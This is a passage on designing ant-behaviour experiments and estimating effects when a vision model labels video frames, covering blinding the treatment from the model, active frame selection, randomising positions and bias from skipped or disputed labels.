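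The precision of the estimate also depends on what it is meant to describe. If the biologists only want to know what human labels would have shown on these 44 videos, frames drawn at random from all the videos in an arm are effectively independent. If they want to draw conclusions about other ants, the number of ant groups limits the precision, even if every frame is labelled.

Letting the model choose which frames to label, such as those where it is least certain, can be valid if every frame has a known chance of selection and the calculation accounts for it. However, *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports intervals that missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events with a limited number of labels. The same problem could arise with grooming, which can also be rare.

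### Designing the experiment to avoid the problem

Keeping a cue out of the recording is often easier than detecting its influence later. Cadei and colleagues argue that a double-blind experiment should also hide the treatment from the model, as the two ant experiments did by using invisible treatments.

If a treatment leaves a drop of liquid, the control ants could receive the same liquid without the active ingredient. This requires more handling, and the experiment then measures only the effect of the ingredient. Some treatments are impossible to disguise, and an encoder may pick up traces that people cannot see. The team could test for these traces by filming the focal ants before adding their nestmates and checking whether a classifier can identify the treatment. Even if the treatment is invisible, ambiguous frames still cause shrinkage, so the team may still need some target labels.

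Randomising positions separates the treatment from the pen lines, but a few batches may not be enough. If a coin toss decides which of two treatments each group gets, there is a 44% chance that after five batches at least one of the nine positions has had only one treatment. The team could instead require each position to receive both treatments at least twice, but an observer who knows this rule may be able to guess some of the later assignments.

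The team could also change the marked floor between batches or vary the lamps. More varied footage is harder to learn from, so the model may need more labels. Cadei and colleagues point out that keeping a setting constant throughout training also prevents the model from linking it to the outcome. However, the model may then perform badly when the laboratory buys new lamps.

Selecting whole videos at random from all the batches adds little work, because experts usually label whole videos anyway. According to Cadei and colleagues' 2024 paper, labelling individual frames takes much more time per frame. Labelling short clips from every video might be a reasonable compromise.

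Observers also have to label the clips they find difficult. If they skip clips where the rim hides the ants, and the ants groom more near the wall, the remaining labels will understate grooming. In a test on house prices, Song and colleagues found that every method, including the one that used only the labels, was biased when the chance of having a label depended on the missing value itself. When observers disagree about a clip, Cadei and colleagues recommend recording the degree of disagreement instead of the majority's answer, which means paying more than one person to watch the same clip.
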